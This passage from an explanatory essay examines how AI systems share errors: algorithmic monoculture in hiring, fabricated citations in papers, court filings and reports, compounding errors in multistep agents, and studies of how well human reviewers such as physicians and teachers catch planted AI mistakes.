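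Part of the explanation is that pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days, so someone who played badly once brought the same results to every application during that time. Some employers also used the same model, so a rejection by one guaranteed a rejection by another.

The harm also fell on some groups more than others. Across all positions combined, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. Those rates pass the usual American screening test for discrimination, which says each group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's. But 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black people.

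The rejections may not have been errors. Bommasani and colleagues didn't test whether the games predict job performance, and employers who judge well should agree about an unsuitable applicant. The researchers compared their results with an experiment that sent résumés to 108 large American firms, where the pattern of rejections was close to what independent decisions would produce. But the experimenters had designed the fictitious résumés to be about equally appealing, which removed much of the variation in quality that might lead employers to reject the same people. The contrast with pymetrics therefore probably overstates the effect of sharing a vendor.

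The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. In a more realistic simulation, people had to submit 25 applications before their chance of being rejected everywhere fell below 0.1%. They would have needed ten if the decisions had been independent.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with language models. Twenty firms used randomly chosen models to rank real résumés for the same job, and each interviewed its top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each firm had ranked them at random. If all twenty had used the same model, they would have interviewed the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would have got no interview. Some applicants were presumably poor matches for the job, so the 20% isn't an error rate.

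### Does a shared algorithm leave more people out?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the worry about exclusion is largely mistaken. If there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. The runner-up at the first firm can still be hired by the next, because the first firm's favorite is no longer available. They add that one algorithm may be easier to check for discrimination than a complicated interaction among many.

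Some of Kim and colleagues' results support this argument. In simulated markets where each firm had one job to fill, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model. The favored applicants had several offers to choose from.

The firms did worse with a single model, which left more of the best applicants without a job than a mixture of models did. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, had already shown in theory that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even when it is more accurate for each firm that uses it. But accuracy matters too. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, firms did best with the latest model from each of several companies, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models.

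Hedden and Raghavan's argument about numbers applies only when there is a fixed number of places. Medicaid has no such limit, so when Colorado's software wrongly denied coverage to cancer patients, no one else got coverage in their place. A wrong diagnosis or a false accusation of fraud also harms one person without benefiting another. In all these cases, a second system that makes the same error gives the person no recourse.

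### Are the questions just hard?

Two unrelated models can often get the same questions wrong simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy, and both models always get them right. The other half are hard, and each model gets them right half the time, independently of the other. Each model scores 75%. An analyst who saw only those scores and assumed the errors were independent would expect both models to be wrong on about 6% of questions, but they are both wrong on 12.5%. Their errors therefore appear to have a correlation of 0.33.

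Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this objection to the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues, including Garg, had used. They used a method from educational testing to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then measured how much agreement was left. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the difficulty estimates included how tempting a particular wrong answer was. After this adjustment, the correlations on Helm shrank dramatically, and some became slightly negative. On Hugging Face, some of the similarity remained and appeared to follow model families and developers.

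The result also depends on which models an analyst includes. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models on Helm, the models' excess similarity almost vanished, because the method classified the questions they got wrong as hard. When the researchers added other companies' models, some of which answered those questions correctly, the similarity among OpenAI's models reappeared. Helm's models may therefore have little in common beyond failing hard questions, or the whole collection may be too uniform for the method to detect what they share, and the researchers say they can't tell which. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

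One way to avoid this circularity is to measure difficulty without using the models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), a study of panels of AI judges, measured it by how much 100 people disagreed about each question. That measure explained at most about a third of the gap between the panels' accuracy and the accuracy that independent voting would achieve. Many of the mistakes that models share are therefore on questions that people don't especially disagree about.

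*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) reaches a more moderate conclusion than either side. Gorecki and Hardt tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. The models were similar, but people were rarely left without recourse, and changing the prompt produced some variety even within one model. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Kim and colleagues' 20%. When each firm interviews only a quarter of applicants, far more people can be rejected by every firm than when most applicants pass.

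Whether hard questions explain the shared mistakes matters less to the people affected than to those who build or buy the systems. A patient with two identical wrong answers is no better off if the question was hard. Jo and colleagues don't deny that the answers coincide, but they question what this reveals about the models. A buyer who wants independent systems needs to know the cause, because a different supplier may not help. Gorbett and colleagues used models' internal numbers to read their verdicts on claims, and found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the verdicts.

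### Do people with the same training share errors too?

People also make the same mistakes as one another. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues point out in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) that hiring managers with the same social biases will mistakenly reject similar people even without software. An outdated recommendation in a medical textbook can mislead everyone who studied from it.

The available figures suggest that people's errors are less alike than those of language models. At a correlation of 0.2, the middle of the range Spiro cites, three forecasters are equivalent to about 2.1 independent opinions, compared with 1.2 for the three models. Kohli estimates 4.0 to 5.8 effective opinions for human annotators, depending on the task, and 2.2 to 2.5 for nine language models. But even a small correlation limits what a crowd can add, since at 0.2 a thousand people are equivalent to no more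 than five independent opinions.

Doctors or lawyers in one country probably make more similar errors than a correlation of 0.2 implies. They study similar material and follow the same guidelines, while the website forecasters and text annotators in these comparisons have varied backgrounds. But professionals also make mistakes from fatigue, haste or a misread page, and a colleague is unlikely to make the same mistake on the same case. A fair test would give a group of doctors and several models the same cases and compare how often each group's errors coincide.

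People and models may also make the same errors, since models learn from what people write. Spiro compared the average bias of the models with that of Metaculus forecasters across five subjects. Before ChatGPT's launch, the correlation was 0.87, and both the models and the forecasters overestimated the chance of "yes" on technology questions by about 25 percentage points. Such an overlap would make a human reviewer less likely to notice the models' mistakes, because the wrong answer would already seem reasonable. But five subjects are too few to establish a pattern, and the correlation was −0.28 in the 60 questions that closed after the launch.

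## Do errors survive checks and spread into later work?

Many errors survive checks, at least in scientific papers, where researchers have counted them. The best evidence concerns invented citations, meaning references to papers or court rulings that don't exist. These are easier to count than most false statements, because checking that a source exists takes less research than checking that a claim is true. There is much less evidence about whether invented citations later mislead anyone.

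### How many cited papers don't exist?

The largest count comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Three of its four sources are preprint archives: arXiv (mathematics, physics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published journal articles.

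Their software searched two large scholarly databases for the title of each cited work and matched 95.1%. A language model then discarded entries that weren't academic references and helped repair titles the software had misread, which cut the unmatched share to 1.54%. The researchers looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar and counted a title as unmatched if they still couldn't verify it.

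An unmatched reference isn't necessarily an invented one. It may contain formatting errors or cite a work that the databases don't cover. But the unmatched rate stayed fairly stable from 2020 until ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and then rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated the earlier rate as a baseline for ordinary failures and counted only the excess as hallucinated. In simplified form:

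hallucinated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before ChatGPT

In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led nowhere. In November, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrected the figure to 0.14%, or 13 fabricated references out of 9,012. The original software had garbled many of the identification numbers when it read the references from PDF files, so real papers looked invented. The same fault would have garbled references from 2021 too, so subtracting the 2021 rate as a baseline would have removed most of the error.

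Zhao and colleagues estimated the following excess for August 2025, the last month in their data:

| Archive | Papers examined since 2020 | Hallucinated share of references | Hallucinated citations that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

They estimate the total for 2025 at 146,932, assuming the trends continued until December. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they examined one paper in ten and evidently scaled up the result.

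AI is probably the main cause of the increase. On arXiv, subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing had higher rates of hallucinated citations (a correlation of 0.44), and so did individual papers with more of these signs. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about eighteen months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI tools began searching the web and compiling references for users at that time.

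However, a baseline can't correct for a measurement error that grows over time. If databases are slow to list new work, the latest papers will have more unmatched references because they cite more of that work. The Google Scholar search should have caught many of these cases, and a delay in listing wouldn't explain why papers with more signs of AI writing have more unmatched references.

The method also misses a lot. Its coverage is poor for niche publications and for fields that leave titles out of references. It looks only for nonexistent titles, so a real title with invented authors counts as a match. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, found a reference with a real title, the correct conference and an entirely wrong list of authors. Zhao and colleagues add that it is more common to cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't contain, which their method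 can't detect.

### Do other counts agree?

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used software to check 2.2 million citations from 56,381 papers published at eight leading AI and computer security conferences between 2020 and 2025. Sixteen people then spent about a month checking the 2,530 flagged citations by hand, and found that more than half were real. The team confirmed 739 as invalid, of which 603 were untraceable and 136 had serious mistakes such as a wrong title. The invalid citations appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the total.

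The share of papers with an invalid citation was between 0.76% and 0.98% in every year from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025. The average for the earlier years was 0.89%, so by the same subtraction as Zhao and colleagues use, about 45% of the affected papers in 2025 were above the usual number. Attributing all the affected papers to AI would more than double its apparent effect.

Invented references increased much more in computational linguistics. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three of the field's main conferences in 2024 and 2025. The share of affected papers rose from 0.28% to 2.59% in one year, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

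In medicine, a team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked 97.1 million references in articles from PubMed Central. The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 articles, according to a news release from the University of Eastern Finland. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of articles with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

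These medical figures are far lower than those of Zhao and colleagues, whose estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone is twice what Topaz's team found in more than three years. A likely reason is that Topaz's team excluded references without a PubMed identification number, according to Practical Neurology, and an invented paper may well have none. The team also checked how often the references its system flagged were really fabricated, but not how many fabricated ones it missed. Its count is therefore best read as a minimum, and the true number in medical journals could be many times higher. Still, all the studies that tracked the rate over time found a sharp recent rise.

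### How many get past moderators and editors?

Zhao and colleagues come close to measuring the share of errors that escape checks. They obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. But they estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent citations got past the moderators. arXiv doesn't ask moderators to check reference lists, so the moderators probably rejected most of those manuscripts for other faults.

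Journals didn't do much better, despite having more time and expert reviewers. Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references, checked the published versions, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated citations were still there. The sample includes only preprints that were later published, so it misses any with worse reference lists that journals may have rejected. The figure would also be inflated if some of the citations counted as hallucinated were real sources that the matching failed to find, since editors have no reason to remove those.

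Journals in the top tenth by scientific impact had markedly fewer hallucinated citations, and those in the bottom tenth had markedly more. Among the journals in between, impact made no consistent difference.

One reason so many bad references survive is that most affected papers contain only a few, and an editor who would notice a wholly invented list can easily miss one bad entry among forty. In GhostCite, nearly nine in ten of the affected papers had a single invalid citation. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by 0.1 points. Fabricated references were more concentrated in the survey papers that İlter checked, where two papers contained eleven of the thirteen, but that sample had only 50 papers.

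Papers with invented citations also tend to come from less experienced researchers. On arXiv, the last-named authors on these papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than authors on comparable papers. By 2025, that gap in output had largely closed. The researchers most likely to include invented citations have therefore increased their output faster than their peers, so the number of invented citations would have risen even if nobody had become more careless.

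### What happens after publication?

Journals do sometimes retract these papers. The Chinese article *谁的锅？* ("Whose fault?"; Li and Mei, 2026) describes a commentary on the aging brain that *PNAS*, a leading American journal, published in September 2025 and retracted in July 2026. Its authors had used Microsoft's Copilot to turn PubMed identification numbers into formatted references and hadn't checked the result. Most of the references matched nothing in public databases. Since the authors started from identification numbers, they presumably had real papers in mind, so the false references may be weak evidence that their claims were unsound.

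Experienced editors can make the same mistake. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial by the editors of one of its education journals because they couldn't explain its fake references. The editorial had been online for about six months.

Most affected papers stay as they are. When Topaz's team did its audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the articles it identified and had acted on about 45. Many publishers probably didn't know about the problem, so this figure mainly shows how rarely anybody had noticed. But noticing an error doesn't guarantee that it gets corrected. In November 2025, a pharmacy journal published a paper that cited a nonexistent *Nature* article and credited it to a cofounder of Retraction Watch, which reports on such errors. The reference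 was still there a year later, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026).

### How does a false citation spread?

Google Scholar creates records for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. If a paper cites something that doesn't exist, the fake reference can get its own record, and a later author who looks it up may take that record as proof that the work exists. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay traced one such reference and found it in papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Zhao and colleagues found that a growing share of references match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them.

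Their own estimate would miss an invented paper that had spread widely enough, because they accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar consistently showed several papers citing a work with that title.

The best-documented example of copying is a wrong title for a paper about a method called AugMix. Xu, Qiu and colleagues found it in sixteen conference papers, and Google Scholar listed 220 citations under it. They identified the likely source as a button on the reviewing website OpenReview, not a language model. The button produced the wrong title when people used it to copy a reference. In their survey, 39 of 94 researchers admitted pasting in references without checking them. AI is now supplying new false references to people who already had this habit.

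The AugMix error did little damage because the paper exists and readers can find it. A reference to a study that nobody carried out is more dangerous, particularly in medicine. According to the University of Eastern Finland, other articles have already cited some of the fabricated references that Topaz's team found, and some appear in systematic reviews, which combine the evidence on a treatment and inform clinical care. This does not show that a fabricated reference changed any review's conclusion.

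### Invented cases in court

The researcher Damien Charlotin started the main database of invented legal citations in April 2025. By November 23, 2026, it listed 2,334 cases worldwide, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). It includes court decisions in cases where generative AI produced false content, usually citations, and some where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Most of the listed cases involve people representing themselves, as *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) points out.

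Charlotin's count of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, even though more people have been filing lawsuits without a lawyer. The fourth-quarter count was 117 by late November, but will probably grow as more decisions come to light. Charlotin credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem in the courts. But Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* found that the free and cheap models, which people who can't afford a lawyer are likely to use, are probably not improving on legal questions.

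Lawyers still make these mistakes too. In a case before the High Court in London, a senior barrister for the Crown Prosecution Service cited a precedent that didn't exist. The Guardian understood that it came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a passage quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). Two judges called the barrister's explanation "unsatisfactory". Corrections can also fail. Masnick (2026) reported on Techdirt that lawyers for an American campaign group cited fake cases, then filed a corrected brief that contained more of them.

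Charlotin's database consists almost entirely of cases in which somebody noticed the false material, so its total doesn't show how many errors courts missed or how many changed a ruling. At least one did. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial judge's order in a divorce dispute because it relied on two cases that didn't exist. The opposing lawyer had prepared the order and the judge had signed it. The appeals court suspected that AI had invented the cases but didn't establish that it had.

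If the losing side had not appealed, the order would have stood. Such cases may be more common in lower courts, where parties often have no lawyer and seldom appeal, but nobody has counted them.

### Official and corporate reports

Governments and companies have also published invented sources. In May 2025, the White House's Make America Healthy Again Commission released a report on children's health that cited studies that didn't exist. Officials at first blamed "formatting issues" and then issued a revised version. Hale (2026), writing on the technology site TechRadar, says a report on AI by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG was full of hallucinations.

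In both cases outsiders exposed the errors after publication, so the institutions' own checks had failed. But critics haven't shown that either set of false references changed a policy or a client's decision. An official report may cite studies to support a policy that its authors had already chosen, in which case removing the false ones wouldn't change the policy. This doesn't excuse the report, but it affects any estimate of the harm.

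Reports are also harder to study than papers or court filings. No index covers everything that consultants and government departments publish, and nobody has to rule on whether a report's sources exist. Zhao and colleagues expect invented material to be more common in such documents than in science, and less likely to be corrected, which is plausible, but they can't test this with their data.

### Does repetition make false material look legitimate?

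In *The Invisible Ripple Effect* (2026), the law professor Eldar Haber argues that errors from AI systems can survive checks and spread into later work. He describes a process in which a professional accepts a false statement from an AI system, a court or journal fails to catch it, and others cite the result. Each citation makes the statement look better supported. Haber argues that human mistakes tend to differ from one another, while one model can give the same invented precedent to lawyers at many firms. Because the lawyers seem to have found it separately, they appear to confirm one another.

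Whether models repeat their inventions in this way depends on what they invent. When Xu, Qiu and colleagues asked models for citations several times, the invented ones recurred much less often than the real ones, so two lawyers who ask the same question may well get different fake cases. Software is closer to what Haber describes. Programmers often build on "packages", ready-made pieces of code that they download by name, and language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Haber cites a study of 576,000 code samples in which 43% of the invented names came up consistently when the researchers repeated the query. In another case Haber cites, somebody uploaded a package under a name that a model had invented, and people downloaded it thousands of times.

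Haber searched American federal decisions from 1980 to 2022 and found none in which a court had punished a lawyer for citing a nonexistent case. More than 75 such cases followed in about two and a half years. This is a large change, but it doesn't show that false precedents have become accepted, because these courts identified the false material and refused to rely on it. Haber acknowledges that a detected error can't show what would have happened if nobody had noticed it. That is fair, but it also means that the lack of known examples can't count against the theory.

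Correction records suggest that the danger varies by field. In court, the other side gains by exposing a false citation, and a judge has to decide what to do about it. Science has no opponent with the same motive, which is consistent with how rarely publishers act. Haber's account is therefore more convincing for journals than for contested lawsuits. It may also apply to uncontested lawsuits, where no opponent is looking for mistakes.

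In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), however, Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and false news were exaggerated. People could already find far more false content than they had time or desire to read. Producing more of it need not lead more people to believe it, because AI does little to change the demand for it.

Part of this applies to citations. Few readers look up a paper's references, and a reference that nobody looks up is unlikely to change anyone's mind by itself. But Simon and colleagues were writing about people who choose what to read and often seek out stories that suit them. A doctor reading a systematic review has good reason to trust what the journal has published and isn't looking for false content. Here, a larger supply of errors could well produce more false beliefs, because the reader isn't choosing between true and false versions.

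### Can models learn from earlier models' mistakes?

Developers train language models on scientific papers and web pages, some of which now contain AI-made errors. Zhao and colleagues warn that future models could learn today's false citations, though they didn't measure this. Kalai and colleagues' work on hallucination suggests how this might happen. Models are most reliable on facts that appear many times in their training text. If ten papers copy the same invented reference, a model has no direct way to distinguish that reference from a real but little-known study cited by ten papers.

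The experiment usually cited on this question measured overall decline rather than the spread of individual errors. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text written by the previous one. Rare material disappeared first, and later models produced increasingly poor text. The decline was much milder when the researchers kept a tenth of the original human text in each round. Developers also mix in human writing and filter what they collect, so a general collapse is unlikely. A few specific false facts could still get through, because a filter that removes clumsy text would keep a false reference that is well formatted.

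### Do small errors add up over many steps?

Errors can also spread within a single task. An AI agent is a system that carries out a job in many steps, such as searching, writing code and running it, with each step building on earlier ones. If every step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent and nobody corrects a mistake, the chance that all n steps succeed is

P(all succeed) = pⁿ

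If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a hundred-step job without an error only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). Skeptics often use this calculation to argue that AI agents can't do long tasks.

The arithmetic is right but the assumptions rarely hold, because agents can notice and repair many of their mistakes. A program that won't run produces an error message, and the agent can try again. If the agent catches a share c of its errors and always repairs those it catches, the formula becomes

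P(no error remains) = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))ⁿ

With p still at 0.99, catching half of the errors raises the chance of a clean result after 100 steps from 37% to 61%. Catching nine tenths raises it to 90%. The reliability of a long task therefore depends as much on how well the agent finds mistakes as on how often it makes them.

It is also doubtful that errors at different steps are independent. If an agent makes most of its errors on certain confusing tasks, more of its other runs will finish without any than if its errors were spread evenly. In an extreme case, 1% of runs might go wrong at every step and the rest at none, so each step would succeed 99% of the time and so would the whole job. Some mistakes also don't ruin the result, since an agent may open the wrong file and then open the right one.

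Earlier errors can also make later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues gave models a long series of simple additions and planted errors in the record of the models' earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the more likely the models were to get the next step wrong. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

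AI agents are best at fixing mistakes that have a visible effect. An agent that calls a nonexistent function soon gets an error message, but one that puts a nonexistent study into a report can go on to summarize it and base a recommendation on it without getting any error. A second model might catch the mistake by searching for the study. If it relies on its own knowledge instead, it may accept the false claim, because models tend to make the same errors.

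## Does human review catch the errors?

In published studies, reviewers have removed from about a third to almost nine tenths of the errors. The share seems to depend a lot on whether the reviewer knows the facts independently of the draft.

### The case for relying on reviewers

Hospitals and police departments normally have a competent person read, correct and sign a model's draft before releasing it, so the error rate in what reaches the public differs from the model's raw error rate.

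The reviewer also has information the model lacks. A doctor who was in the room remembers whether the patient mentioned diabetes. The doctor also has a reason to check the note, because whoever signs it is responsible for it. *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* (Bala, 2026) quotes Australian safety guidance under which responsibility for an AI scribe's accuracy "remains with the clinician".

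Some evidence supports relying on human review. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in health care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found one invented passage, which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six physicians who worked from that draft, all but the least experienced removed the passage.

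Clinicians also reject many of AI's suggestions. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) tracked 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4% of the replies AI had drafted to patients' messages. They weren't simply approving every draft, but people may discard a draft because they dislike its tone or don't plan to reply, rather than because it contains errors.

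*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether doctors in a real clinic copied the chatbot's assessments by comparing their notes with those of doctors who worked without it. Copying should have made the notes differ, but a classifier could barely tell the two sets apart. However, doctors who agreed with a correct assessment would also have written ordinary notes, so the result doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong one.

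### Doctors who received wrong advice

To test whether human reviewers catch AI errors, researchers have to plant some. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues did this in a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations that contained deliberate errors for three of the six cases.

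Three doctors who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the answers. Physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The share of cases in which the physician's first-choice diagnosis was right was 18.3 points lower with flawed advice, after the same adjustment.

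The average understates the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half the cases in the flawed group contained no error. If the whole loss came from the other half, physicians scored about 28 points lower on those cases. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was presumably larger among those who read the advice.

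However, few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong half the time. If 5% of recommendations were wrong and each did as much damage as in the trial, the average score would fall by about 1.4 points. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better on their own. Some trials that make that comparison found fewer clinical errors with AI advice, but such trials address a different question.

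Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. The suggestions were simulated, and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate.

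Rarer errors would do less total harm if reviewers caught the same share of them, but reviewers might miss a larger share. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health-care quality, warns that people monitor a system less carefully when it is highly reliable. If reviewers caught 60% of errors when one note in ten had one, but only 20% when one note in twenty did, 4% of notes would go out with an error in both cases. These catch rates are invented, and none of these trials varied the frequency of errors to measure how much actual catch rates fall.

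### Would a colleague's mistake have done the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu say in response to the Pakistani trial that wrong advice from a human colleague has a similar effect. An earlier experiment, described in The Medical Republic's *Do AI doctors dream of electric patients?*, supports them. Researchers led by Susanne Gaube and Harini Suresh gave about 260 doctors inaccurate advice and attributed it to either a colleague or an AI. The doctors were less accurate whichever source they thought it came from.

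This is good evidence that people are not uniquely gullible about machines. It gives less support to human review, which depends on reviewers catching errors, even if they are just as bad at catching a colleague's.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8 and others saw work that deserved a 2, so the grade was always wrong. A checklist marked each of the five parts of the student's answer as correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the right grade by counting. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had assigned the 5 and the other half that an AI had.

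Teachers who saw the harsh grade ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given it and 1.59 points, or 14% farther, if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated the gap at 0.30 points, or 22%. With the lenient grade, the label made no statistically significant difference, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as 0.30 points.

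The size of the remaining error matters more for human review than the effect of the label. The original grade was three points off. When it was too harsh, teachers removed only about half of the error on average, whoever they thought had made it. They did worse with the lenient grade, and their corrected grades were still 1.8 to 1.9 points from the fair mark. The task involved counting ticks on a list, so most of the failure looks like ordinary anchoring on a number someone else supplied. That fits the reply by Zwaan and colleagues, with a modest extra penalty for AI when it is strict.

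Goulas and colleagues attribute the extra penalty mainly to teachers seeing the strict AI as competent. This explanation is doubtful because they asked about competence only after the teachers had chosen a grade, and they reported that teachers rated the AI's ability below the human grader's in both versions of the experiment. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou calls that pattern "counterintuitive and concerning". Those comparisons are also uncertain, but they don't support the hope that people who know AI well will be its best checkers.

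### Messages and notes

Generative AI more often gives reviewers a page of prose than a single judgment such as a diagnosis or a grade. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well reviewers catch errors in such prose in an *npj Digital Medicine* study of 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, each physician handled 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors.

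On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each faulty draft, and only one fixed all four. Yet 90% said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use. In the formula for uncaught errors, a two-thirds miss rate makes the share that escapes checks about 0.67. At that rate, the hypothetical clinic that produces 500 faulty notes a year would pass on 333 of them, instead of the 200 it passes on when reviewers miss 40%. Four drafts are too few to establish a general rate, and physicians may take more care with real patients or less care when they are busy.

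The best data on what doctors do with real drafts come from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in the summer of 2024, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that of the 960 notes with usable editing data, physicians left 143 (14.9%) unedited. They changed a median of 9% of the words. Some physicians changed under 2% on average and one changed 69%.

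The 14.9% of notes left unedited isn't good evidence of carelessness, though the figure circulates as a sign of it. A doctor may have read an unedited note closely and approved it. The physicians assessed 356 drafts in detail and found nothing wrong with about two thirds of them, so one might expect far more than a seventh of notes to need no changes.

Hallucinations appeared in 11.5% of the drafts the physicians assessed, and 18% omitted something that belonged in the note. In 19 drafts (5.3%), the physician judged that an error could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft wrongly included a diabetes diagnosis, and another included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin. Taylor and colleagues didn't examine the signed notes, so it's unknown how many of the 19 errors remained in them. Physicians could also report only the errors they noticed, and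 omissions are hard to notice because the reader has to remember what was left out.

### Can a warning make reviewers more careful?

In June 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues posted a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. For every physician, the advice contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. The second was a score and a traffic light for each case, which the researchers produced by averaging the ratings of three language models from other families.

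Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The improvement is real but its size is uncertain, and the trial can't separate the effect of the general cue from that of the traffic light. If most of the improvement came from the traffic light, it depended on the other models recognizing the error. They had a fair chance of doing so here because people had planted the errors. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, models from other companies often make it too, so the light might be green, which could leave the physician worse off than having no light.

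Reviewers can also fail by changing good output. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI predictions didn't improve professional radiologists' performance on average because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Medical Economics describes research in which adding a human checker made results significantly worse when AI alone outperformed people.

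This is consistent with the trials with planted errors. A reviewer who can't tell good advice from bad will accept some of the bad and reject some of the good. Telling reviewers to be more skeptical makes them accept less bad advice but also reject more good advice. The Pakistani traffic light is more promising than a general warning because it directs reviewers' suspicion to particular cases.

### How much reading does checking take?

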